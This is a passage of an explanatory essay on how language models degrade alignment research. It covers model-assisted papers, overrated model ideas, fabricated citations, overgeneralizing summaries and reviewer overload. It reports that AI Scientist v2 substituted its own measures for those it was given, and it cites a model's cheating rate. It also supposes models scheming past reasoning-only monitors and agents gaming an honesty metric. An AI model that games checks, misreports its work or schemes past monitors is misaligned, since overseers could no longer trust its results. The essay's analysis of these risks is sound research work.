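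They inferred model use from the abstracts. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. If the words of a later abstract were close enough to those of the rewritten versions, they counted the paper as model-assisted and its author as a model user from then on. These authors' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN, relative to that of similar authors who hadn't started using models. The largest rise, 89.3%, was on bioRxiv among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, probably because models save more work for people writing in a second language. The figures leave out the core AI fields, where output was growing quickly for other reasons.

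The team measured how complex the writing was with the Flesch reading-ease score, which is 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word). A lower score means more complex writing. Text with 20 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word scores about 60, and text with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. The team then checked which preprints posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

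Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no sign of model use, but a lower chance among model-assisted papers. They found the same reversal for longer words and promotional language, and in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference in 2024. The ICLR result is the most relevant to alignment because ICLR is a machine-learning conference. Its scores also don't depend on how long a paper takes to reach print.

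The complexity of model-assisted text probably comes more from its vocabulary than from its sentence structure. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) analysed 21.36 million abstracts from 2020 to 2024 and found that in 2024 vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler.

Kusumegi and colleagues say that these correlations can't establish causes. Authors chose when to start using a model, and someone with several papers almost finished may have had more reason to start. The detector also checks only abstracts and almost certainly misses authors who edit a model's text heavily. The papers it flags may therefore come disproportionately from careless authors, which would partly explain the reversal. A paper still unpublished in June 2024 might have been under review or never submitted.

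The study also doesn't show that polished prose fooled anyone. If referees more often rejected the model-assisted papers with the most elaborate writing, the writing didn't persuade them. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, Mathijs de Vaan, who led the study, worries about weaker articles "that look really good on the outside". That worry applies mainly to quick readers, such as moderators and people skimming a preprint.

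### Ideas that look better than they work

Things other than style also mislead readers. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 49 natural language processing researchers to each write a proposal on new ways of prompting models, for example to make them safer, less biased or more accurate. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and in a small test experts could tell human ideas from model ideas no better than chance.

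In blind reviews on a scale of 1 to 10, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human experts' ideas averaged 4.84. Their overall scores, 4.85 and 4.68, were too close to tell apart. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews, some of which covered another set of model ideas that a team member had picked by hand. The human ideas weren't the experts' best. Of the 49 experts who wrote them, 37 came up with theirs on the spot, and on average, the 49 ranked their ideas in the top 43% of their own past ideas.

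Reviewers' overall scores for ideas correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). Reviewers also didn't agree much with each other. When the team used half of them to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. By the same measure, reviewers of ICLR submissions on language models, who read finished papers, agreed 71.9% of the time.

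In a second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out the ideas, 24 from models and 19 from humans. Each researcher chose some topics and received a random proposal on one of them without knowing who or what had written it. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper on the results. 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code blind.

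| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before and after the experiments | Model ideas, before and after the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91, 4.90 | 5.78, 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40, 4.48 | 5.65, 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83, 4.78 | 6.00, 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60, 3.97 | 5.38, 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. They also ended up lower, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance.

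Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a model's idea would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers who saw the results noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with existing methods, unusual metrics and heavy use of computing power. In six of the model's projects, the researchers replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one to save money and time, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

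Some of the model's ideas did well, including one for making language models more robust by having them generate their own defence strategies, which averaged 4.8 overall, well above the human average. The 24 model ideas had scored somewhat higher as proposals than the model's ideas as a whole, so part of the fall in their scores may be due to lucky initial scores, though probably less than a third of it. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old, and all the ideas were about prompting.

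The size of the fall still matters for alignment, because experts who judged only a written plan overrated the model's ideas in particular. Results eventually test a plan for an experiment, but a conceptual argument may never be tested that way. Its readers, like the first reviewers, then have to judge it by how good it sounds.

### Borrowed ideas

Reviewers had most clearly preferred the model's proposals for their novelty, but some of that novelty was false. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that 50 model-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. Thirty-six of the documents were new proposals made with the code from Si and colleagues' first study, four were examples from that study, and ten were papers by the first version of The AI Scientist.

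The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (a method that matches an earlier one step for step). A 4 meant that much of the method came from two or three earlier papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the earlier papers' authors whether they agreed. Those authors confirmed scores of 4 or 5 for 24% of the documents. The share rises to 36% if it includes cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors.

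Two of the four examples from Si and colleagues' study were among the confirmed cases. One proposed to measure a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph", which a 2023 paper had called a weighted adjacency matrix. The rest of the method also matched, as the 2023 paper's authors confirmed. The earlier reviewers missed this, but they weren't careless, since 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers to argue that an idea wasn't new. They had about half an hour per proposal and several other qualities to judge.

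Software did no better at finding sources. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise the ideas of 480 published papers, then tested whether tools could detect the copies. GPT-4o detected 89.0% when it was shown each copy beside its source, but 68.5% when it had to find the source with an academic search engine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 51.3% using the search engine. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies it was given. A search for matching words fails when the vocabulary has changed, and a reader who doesn't already know the source has the same problem.

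Experts who expect plagiarism may also see it where there is only a resemblance. In four cases, the people who wrote the supposed source lowered the score by two points or more. A bigger flaw in the design is that nobody searched human proposals the same way. Researchers also reinvent and borrow ideas, so the 24% doesn't show that models do it more often.

Someone who reads one proposal at a time can't see how much a model repeats itself. In Si and colleagues' first study, the agent generated 4,000 initial ideas per topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore examines whether the overall spread of models' ideas resembles that of the ideas in human papers.

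### Whether anyone believes the text

When readers can't check a claim, they rely on the person making it. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that model-written text can't serve as testimony, even if a person might have written the same words. Readers treat most statements as testimony, which means they assume that the author believes the statement, reached that belief in a way that usually leads to the truth, and can answer questions about it. They also remember who has been right on which subjects and discount people who have been wrong.

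Text written by a model may state beliefs that nobody holds. When readers see "we tried several probes, and this one seemed the most robust" in an interpretability paper, they infer that somebody tried several probes and formed an impression. But a model can produce that sentence because similar ones are common in papers. If a reader then asks which probes failed, or why the others seemed fragile, there may be nobody who knows.

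TsviBT also argues against publishing a model's draft, whether or not it contains something surprising. If it does, an author who hasn't thoroughly investigated the surprise doesn't know enough to publish it, and an author who has can write something better. If nothing in the draft is surprising, there is little reason to publish it. The weakest of these claims is that an author who has investigated the surprise can write something better. Someone can understand a result well and still write slowly or badly in English, and the large rise in output among researchers in Asia suggests that this is common.

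The argument also matters less when readers can check a claim for themselves. Critics have pointed out that readers often care only about whether a text is accurate, and once a computer has verified a proof, the author's beliefs add nothing to it. By contrast, no reader can repeat all the judgements behind an overall safety assessment, so its value depends heavily on whether someone competent actually made them.

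Raemon gives a variant of the argument in the discussion under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Raemon worries less about false statements of the author's beliefs than about losing the implicit promise that each statement is interesting and adds something to the conversation. A person who spends ten minutes writing a paragraph has at least judged it worth ten minutes. Someone using a model can add a true but pointless paragraph with almost no effort, and the reader has to work out that it is pointless, even if every sentence has been checked for truth.

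Neel Nanda answered that an author can take responsibility for words that a model wrote. He proposed declaring that he stands by a piece "as much as if I'd written it myself", and said he cuts anything a model adds that he would consider false testimony. TsviBT concedes that the objection weakens the more an author changes the model's draft. If an author has thought a sentence through, would have changed it if it were wrong and can defend it under questioning, readers get nearly everything they want from testimony. Tao has a similar rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk on a result.

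The moderators broadly accepted the standard but didn't trust people to apply it. One was surprised by how badly authors judge whether they really stand behind a model's text. Another said that new users regularly post slop while declaring that they stand behind it, and that established users with high scores make the same mistake, though less often. The same moderator trusted authors' judgement even less as models become more persuasive.

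They gave no figures, and they are bound to notice failures more than successes. When an author has caught every problem in a model's draft, the post looks like ordinary human writing, and the site's detector classified Nanda's four posts as human-written. Nobody knows how many such posts there are, or how often a declaration like his is true. Researchers could test such declarations by planting errors in model-written drafts of people's own work, asking the authors to edit until they would stand by every sentence, and counting the errors that remain.

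## How errors spread through citations, summaries and later research

Once a flawed paper is public, other authors can cite it, models can summarise it, and agents can plan new experiments around it. People spread errors in these ways long before language models, including in one well-documented case from medicine.

### How a weak claim gained authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, through the scientific literature. Many researchers believed that β amyloid, a protein known for injuring the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in these patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in the PubMed index that addressed the belief up to October 2007, and found 242 papers with 675 citations among them on this point.

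His analysis depends on ten papers with original data. Four supported the belief, but they all came from one laboratory and had major technical weaknesses, such as not counting how many fibres were affected. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in all. They found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical muscle sample contains thousands.

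The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, and the six critical ones received 6%. Greenberg calls this citation bias. The bias was apparently against the findings rather than particular people, because the laboratory that wrote the four supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones.

Many authors cited only reviews, or studies of animals and cell cultures, that contained no data on whether patients' muscles had the protein. Greenberg measured the effect by counting chains of citations, such as a 2006 paper that cites a 2001 review that cites a 1993 experiment. Chains multiply quickly because a new paper that cites a review adds a chain for every one that already starts at that review. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553, compared with 28 chains for the critical view. Four reviews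 by one research group were part of 95% of all chains.

Some authors also misreported the findings they cited. One experiment had found neither β amyloid nor the protein it comes from in three of five patients, and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirming the belief, and within ten years those three citations had led to 7,848 chains of supportive citations. Other authors presented a guess as fact. An early paper had suggested that the deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease, and a later paper stated that they come first and cited the early paper as support. Of the 37 citations used to support this claim about timing, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

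Greenberg then simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the critical work available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers became as authoritative as the supportive ones, so selective citation was enough to produce the imbalance. He also found biased or invented support in eight of the nine grant proposals that the US National Institutes of Health released to him.

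He did not test whether the belief was true, and another reader might have classified some of the statements differently. He picked a belief that many people had accepted, so the case can't show how often this happens. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* also describes this pattern, among 51 studies of an operation to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. An article that questioned whether the operation works received only two citations in that network.

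### References to works that don't exist

Language models can add a new kind of error to this process by hallucinating references, which means citing works that do not exist. *GhostCite* (2026) gives the example of a NeurIPS 2025 paper that cites "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection" by Alex Brown and James Wilson, which no major database lists. People produce untraceable references too. A security paper from 2022, before ChatGPT's release, cited a conference paper that doesn't appear in that conference's proceedings.

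The most quoted rate for 2026 is that one paper in 277 contains a fabricated reference. It comes from a letter that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026. The team searched the Open Access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full articles, as the university's own announcement, Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, and Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) correctly report. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) instead describes the papers as indexed in PubMed, a larger catalogue of biomedical research.

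The audit covered about 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The rate of one in 277 applies only to the last seven weeks of that period. It was one in 2,828 for 2023 and one in 458 for 2025. The team's software looked up 97.1 million references by their identifiers, compared each with the record it found, and searched for the title elsewhere if the two didn't match. The team counted 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The audit also reports 57 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026, which is higher than the rate of 36 affected papers per 10,000 (one in 277) because some papers contain several.

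The true rate could be higher or lower. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the software's precision was 91%, so about one flag in eleven was a false alarm. Practical Neurology reports that the team didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed and excluded references without a PubMed identifier. The team also couldn't tell what caused each fabrication. Possible sources include careless use of models, deliberate fraud and businesses that sell fake papers.

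Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the overall share of hallucinated references without judging each one. They tried to match the titles of 111 million references with entries in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. Some titles always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, and the share that failed was fairly stable until late 2022. The team treated any rise above that level as hallucination. For example, if 1% of titles had failed before ChatGPT and 1.4% failed now, the estimate would be 0.4%.

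By August 2025, the estimated share of references that were hallucinated had reached 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. Projecting the trend to the end of the year gave a total of 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025.

The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references in PubMed Central. Topaz's team found about 51 per 10,000 papers in late 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so its rate was roughly 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' rate is about 20 times higher, partly because it must include fabricated references without identifiers, which Topaz's team didn't count. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure conservative, but it would be inflated if anything other than fabrication made titles harder to match after 2022. Both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, and this shared finding is stronger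 evidence than either rate.

Zhao and colleagues found that invented references on arXiv, where most alignment preprints appear, were spread across many papers, usually with only a few in each. The share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. Readers therefore can't avoid invented references by ignoring obviously bad papers. Rates of invented references were higher in computer science than in most fields, and higher in papers whose abstracts showed more signs of model use.

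Three counts come from conferences closer to alignment:

- In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined conferences on language processing. Papers with hallucinated references rose from 20 in 2024 (0.28%) to 275 in 2025 (2.59%).
- Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025.
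- GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, reported a much lower count for NeurIPS 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which uses the company's data, puts it at 100 citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers scanned, or 1.1%.

Russinovich and colleagues also counted real works with badly wrong author lists, which may explain some of the difference between the NeurIPS figures. False positives from their software, RefChecker, may explain more of it. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker on 104 references they had verified by hand. It caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. The test covered only three documents and used a broader definition of a faulty reference. Four other tools wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of the good references, so a person has to check whatever such software flags.

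Invented references have already begun to spread. Topaz says that other papers cite some of the invented references his team found, and that some appear in systematic reviews, which doctors use to choose treatments. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Many authors copy reference entries without opening the work. The librarian Aaron Tay summarises a *GhostCite* survey of 97 researchers, in which 41.5% said they paste entries in without checking them.

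This copying can let invented references pass the checks meant to catch them. Google Scholar sometimes creates an entry for a work only because other papers cite it, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries that matched no real publication. Their own method accepted a title if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it, so it would have accepted an invented reference that enough authors had copied.

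A single invented reference does limited harm, because readers who look it up will find nothing. It matters more as a sign that the author didn't check the text, which is why arXiv now bans authors for a year for including one. These audits don't cover LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where authors mostly cite by linking and readers can check a reference with one click.

### Real works cited for claims they don't support

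A reference can also point to a real paper that doesn't support the claim it is cited for. Someone might cite the 2018 debate paper for the claim that debate between AI systems leads human judges to the truth, but the paper's theorem doesn't establish anything about human judges. Every tool that Badalova and Mayr tested should still pass this reference, because the paper exists and the title and authors are right.

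Better search tools remove invented references, but they can still misdescribe real papers. Tay explains how several academic search systems appear to work: they retrieve real papers, label each one, and have a model write an answer using the labels. Ordinary code then checks that each label belongs to a retrieved paper and adds the full reference. When Tay ran 100 references from two such systems through a checker, it flagged seven as suspicious. All seven were real works with faulty catalogue entries. But the code can't check whether the model described a paper correctly.

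Human authors often misuse real works. *MyCites* cites a study of 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all, and in another 11.1% the article could be interpreted differently, sometimes as making the opposite point. The 7.2% is many times higher than most estimates for invented references. Zhao and colleagues also think that misused real works are more common than invented references and harder to detect. The ecology figure is for human authors, so we can't tell from it whether models make the problem better or worse.

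Models may also influence which real works authors cite. Zhao and colleagues compared the genuine references in papers that also contained unmatched ones with the references in similar papers. The genuine references in the first group more often cited authors who were already productive and widely cited, though the team calls this evidence only suggestive. If models do steer authors towards prominent work, they could strengthen the citation bias that Greenberg described, even when the references are real.

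### Summaries that drop the limits

Many people now read a model's summary before the paper, or instead of it. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

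A summary can overgeneralise without containing an obvious mistake. Suppose a paper reports that a training method "reduced sycophancy in three small models on our benchmarks". If the summary is "the method reduces sycophancy", a reader could reasonably expect it to work on a large model with real users, which nobody has tested.

The loss can build up when people or models summarise other summaries. Suppose each summary drops an important limitation with the same probability, and nobody goes back to the paper to restore it. If that probability is 26%, the limitation has about a 41% chance (0.74³) of surviving three rounds. If it is 73%, the chance is about 2% (0.27³). A claim could easily go through three rounds, from a paper to a newsletter to a literature review to an agent's notes.

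Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, but even the newest dates from early 2025. The study's rates are therefore a poor guide to the models of late 2026, which could be better or worse. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest measuring this fault with benchmarks and lowering a model's "temperature" setting, which makes its output less random.

People also leave out the limits of findings they cite. Bowkis and colleagues cited Claude Opus 4.7's cheating rate but not the much lower rate when it was told not to cheat. A language model summarising their paper could not restore the lower rate, because the paper doesn't include it.

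### What research agents could inherit

An agent that plans its own study usually starts with a literature search, which in alignment will turn up forum posts. Suppose it finds a popular LessWrong post arguing that models can't scheme without spelling out the plan in their visible reasoning. The post is well written but is based on a test of one small model. The agent accepts the claim as background, builds a monitor that reads only the visible reasoning, runs it on a new model and reports no sign of scheming.

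If a study assumes a claim from a post, its code and counts may be correct even though the claim is wrong. The study would then miss the scheming its readers fear, and a reviewer who reran the experiment would get the same result. Another agent might cite the study in support of the post, although the study had only assumed the post's claim.

Greenberg found that people had done something similar. Researchers justified animal and cell models of the muscle disease by citing experiments that supported the original belief. In 17 papers, those experiments received 31 of the 32 relevant citations. Other authors then cited the models as support for the same belief.

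The claim that agents pick up errors this way is based on argument rather than observation. Kirgis and colleagues' agents reviewed the literature, but the faults that the human reviewers identified were in the agents' own designs and conclusions. Researchers could test the claim by planting a false but persuasive post among an agent's sources and comparing its experiments with those of an agent that never saw the post.

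Bowkis and colleagues also warn about flawed measures. A flawed measure could do more damage than a flawed post, because later agents would train models to score well on it. Suppose one agent defines an honesty score that gives full marks to any answer containing "I'm not certain". A second agent finds a training method that raises the score, mostly by making the model hedge. A third uses the hedging model as its baseline, and a fourth compares five methods and recommends the one whose model hedges most. Each agent reports its score accurately, but none of their conclusions about honesty are supported, because the score rewards a phrase rather than honesty.

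Bowkis and colleagues don't report a case of this, since people still set most of the measures. Luo and colleagues found that the AI Scientist v2 often replaced the measures it was given with its own, which is part of the mechanism, but no later agents built on those results.

### How sound papers can add up to a wrong assessment

Even if every paper is sound, someone can combine them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a laboratory preparing an overall safety assessment of whether its next model is scheming. Each study the laboratory relies on leaves some doubt, and if the doubts have a common source, the studies can have correlated errors, meaning they are all wrong in the same direction.

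In one example, an agent writes ten papers, each with evidence that its successor isn't scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, called the persona selection model. If that theory might be wrong, anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident that the successor isn't scheming.

Some invented numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance, before anyone studies the model, that it is scheming. Each of ten papers has an 80% chance of reporting that the model is safe if it is safe, and a 40% chance if it is scheming, and all ten report that it is safe.

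If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds of scheming, because 0.4/0.8 is one half. The odds start at 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and after ten papers they fall to 0.25/2¹⁰, or about 0.00024. The chance of scheming is then about 0.024%, or one in 4,100.

Suppose that all ten papers share an assumption that has a 30% chance of being false. If it is false, each paper reaches "safe" with probability 0.8 whether or not the model is scheming. The chance that all ten reach "safe" for a safe model is still 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. For a scheming model, it is 0.7 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.3 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.032. The odds of scheming are therefore 0.25 × 0.032/0.107, or about 0.075, which is a chance of about 7%, nearly 300 times the first answer.

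| Papers that all find "safe" | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.78% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 7.0% |
| 100 | practically zero | 7.0% |

After the first few papers, more of the same kind barely help. In a hypothetical group of 100 laboratories in this position, the model is safe in 80 and scheming in 20. The assumption is false in 6 of those 20. Enough papers will expose the scheming in the other 14, but in those 6 the results will look the same as they would for a safe model. However many papers the agents write, 6 of the 86 models that look safe, or about 7%, will be scheming.

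This can happen even if no single paper contains a mistake. Suppose each author allows for the 30% and reports that a scheming model would pass the test with probability 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.52. That figure is correct for each paper alone, but someone who multiplies the ten results together as if they were independent gets a 0.34% chance of scheming, which is still about 20 times too low.

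Different evidence would help far more. Another paper of the same quality that didn't rely on the assumption would lower the chance of scheming from 7% to about 3.6%. An experiment that tested the assumption itself, and reduced the chance that it is false from 30% to 3%, would lower the chance of scheming to below 1%.

In practice, the laboratory will not be given the 30% figure, and it may not notice that the papers share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources: agents that may share weights, training data and reward models; reviewers with the same biases; and common methods and theories. Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers using the same technique. Others cannot be found by comparing papers two at a time. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and notes on a card whether they match, any two of the three facts (the first coin,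 the second coin and the card) are independent, but together they determine the third.

The links can also change suddenly. Suppose many papers rely on the assumption that a model can't manipulate its own training. If a new model learns to do so, those papers all fail together, and an assessment that was reasonable for the previous model becomes overconfident.

Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect automation to make the problem worse, because copies of one model resemble each other more than people do and can write far more papers for an assessment to combine. They don't measure the difference. Si and colleagues' first study found many near-duplicates among the model's ideas, which offers a little support. A laboratory could use models from several developers, but those models learn from much of the same text.

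Relying on a handful of key papers would make the links easier to trace, but the assessment would then depend on who picks the papers. Bowkis and colleagues mention Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how each piece of evidence depends on the others, as a possible aid. They also propose that an agent condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people could check properly. These studies would be scored on how well another agent could use them to predict the original conclusions. However, if the whole body of work rests on one false assumption, studies that score well will probably rest on it too.

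### Whether later research would correct the error

Science has recovered from many shared mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, without good evidence, in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led physicists to abandon it. Errors in alignment research might be corrected in the same way, perhaps faster, since agents can repeat experiments as well as run new ones.

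Bowkis and colleagues, who use the aether example themselves, accept that repeated testing has corrected many errors of judgement, but they argue that it works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. Progress is also uneven, and at any given time most published alignment research could be wrong and researchers might have no way of knowing. Their main objection is that releasing a dangerous model might be what exposes the mistake, and the harm might leave no chance to try again.

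That answer is convincing for the release decision but much less so for the research behind it. People can safely test many claims about today's models, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that researchers can test alignment methods on systems weaker than humans. Such tests could reveal a bad measure or a false assumption years before an assessment depended on it, but they would not show whether the results hold for a much more capable model.

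Even safe, early tests correct a field only if people notice them. In Greenberg's case, the contrary experiments had been in print for about 12 years, and nobody had refuted them, but hardly anyone cited them. He suspects an information cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view because doing so benefits them more than acting on what they know themselves. In theory, a cascade built on a mistake collapses quickly once someone exposes it, but Greenberg doubts that this holds in medicine, where contradicted claims can persist. If agents can write ten papers that rely on a popular assumption in the time a person takes to test it, the one critical result will be even easier to overlook.

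## How volume overloads reviewers and displaces careful work

The experiments that contradicted the muscle-disease belief were rarely cited, even though the literature contained only 242 papers. Alignment researchers have far more than that to read, and the amount is growing because language models have made papers easier to write, while checking them still takes an expert's time.

Dismissing a paper written by a chatbot can easily take longer than producing it. According to Singh (2025), Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, was on a hike when his son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. Within five minutes and a few more prompts, the son had an abstract, a formatted paper with figures and references, and instructions for submitting it to arXiv. Ginsparg says that the abstract and even single paragraphs of such a paper can look reasonable, and that a reader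 notices the missing steps only when trying to follow the logic.

The imbalance is smaller where a computer can do part of the checking, as with formal proofs and benchmark scores, and largest for conceptual arguments. Models can also write reviews quickly, but this helps only if the reviews are correct.

In mid-2025, a LessWrong user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to post an account of a discovery made in conversation with a model. Every answer included LessWrong, and ChatGPT's also included the Alignment Forum. The check was informal, but it suggests one reason a small field might receive a large share of such writing.

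### What a flood does to a filter

Suppose a forum receives 50 sound submissions and 50 flawed ones. Its reviewers accept 80% of the sound ones and 10% of the flawed ones, so the forum publishes 40 sound pieces and 5 flawed ones, making 11% of published pieces flawed. Then 200 more flawed submissions arrive. If the reviewers work as well as before, the forum publishes 25 flawed pieces alongside the same 40 sound ones, and the flawed share rises to 38%. If the reviewers have to hurry, and accept 70% of the sound submissions and 20% of the flawed ones, the flawed share rises to 59%.

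| Situation | Sound work accepted | Flawed work accepted | Flawed share of what readers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 submissions, careful reviewing | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 11% |
| 100 submissions, hasty reviewing | 35 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 22% |
| 300 submissions, careful reviewing | 40 of 50 | 25 of 250 | 38% |
| 300 submissions, hasty reviewing | 35 of 50 | 50 of 250 | 59% |

Odds separate the two effects. If *F* flawed and *S* sound pieces arrive, and reviewers accept a fraction *f* of the flawed and *a* of the sound, the odds that an accepted piece is flawed are (*F*/*S*) × (*f*/*a*). The flood raises *F*/*S* from 1 to 5, which multiplies the odds by 5. Haste raises *f*/*a* from 1/8 to 2/7, which multiplies them by about 2.3. In this example, the flood raises the odds more than haste does, and its effect would be the same even if reviewers never got tired.

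To bring the flawed share back to 11% after the flood, reviewers would have to accept only 2% of flawed work while still accepting 80% of sound work. With a stricter standard, reviewers usually reject more sound work too. *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), by a member of LessWrong's team, similarly argues from experience that the right standard depends on how many new people arrive. The moderators had been approving anything reasonably well written or earnest, even if they thought it was bad, and then voting it down.

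The example is harsh in one respect, because a real increase in submissions would include some good work. If 40 of the 200 extra submissions were sound and reviewing stayed careful, readers would get 72 sound pieces instead of 40, but also 21 flawed ones instead of 5, so 23% of what they read would be flawed. Some readers would accept that trade. Avasthi (2026) argues that a person with agents running overnight can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months, and objects to limiting the amount of published science to what volunteer moderators have time for. The objection is fair for a reader who can test a claim before using it, but weaker for someone preparing an overall safety assessment, who can be misled by a flawed paper and may not find out in time.

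### LessWrong's queue

The most direct evidence from alignment comes from figures LessWrong's moderators have given for their own queue. In mid-2025 Raemon estimated that 10 to 20 new users a day were submitting posts about an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a model. Their evidence was usually a conversation in which someone had prompted the model into playing an AI that was waking up.

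A colleague's table gave a lower figure for the month before, about 8 rejected posts a day, up from fewer than 1 in the past. The table left out 80 rejected comments that month, nearly 3 a day, which bring the total to about 11 a day, near the bottom of Raemon's range. Raemon was still puzzled, because about 30 new users seemed to need processing each morning, and the team seemed to reject more than half of them for slop. One possible explanation was that the team often put the job off, so one morning's queue held several days of submissions. By early 2026, Raemon remembered the figure as 15 to 20 a day.

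The table is better evidence than an impression from one morning's work. But it counts rejections rather than submissions, so some of the rise from under 1 to 8 could come from stricter moderation. LessWrong had introduced a policy on model-written text in March 2025.

Reviewing eight or even 20 posts a day is not much work if the posts are obviously bad. On another occasion, a moderator described spending 5 to 15 minutes a day skimming a dozen clearly model-written posts, or 25 to 75 seconds per post. That is enough time to recognise a post in which a chatbot claims to have awakened, but not to check an experiment.

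In early 2026 Raemon reported that far fewer people were posting about awakenings, and that more were posting about experiments they had run with ChatGPT over several months. These included ablations, which remove part of a model to see what changes, and alterations to the residual stream, the running signal that each layer of a model reads and adds to. Many posters said they weren't experts in machine learning but had made a good-faith effort to check the work. The posts sounded plausible at a glance, though they seldom explained why the experiment should be interesting. The moderators disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was legitimate.

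Raemon didn't count these newer posts, so nobody outside the team can say whether the queue got longer or shorter, but it probably got harder to review. In the example, a more plausible flawed post raises *f* even if *F* stays the same. Two moderators may spend more time arguing over one ablation study than reviewing a week's worth of posts about awakened chatbots.

The types of post that moderators see have kept changing, so they can't rely for long on recognising any one type. Some time after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Raemon described two new users in one week who wanted to post because Claude had told them that reaching its creators was important.

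### Submissions to arXiv

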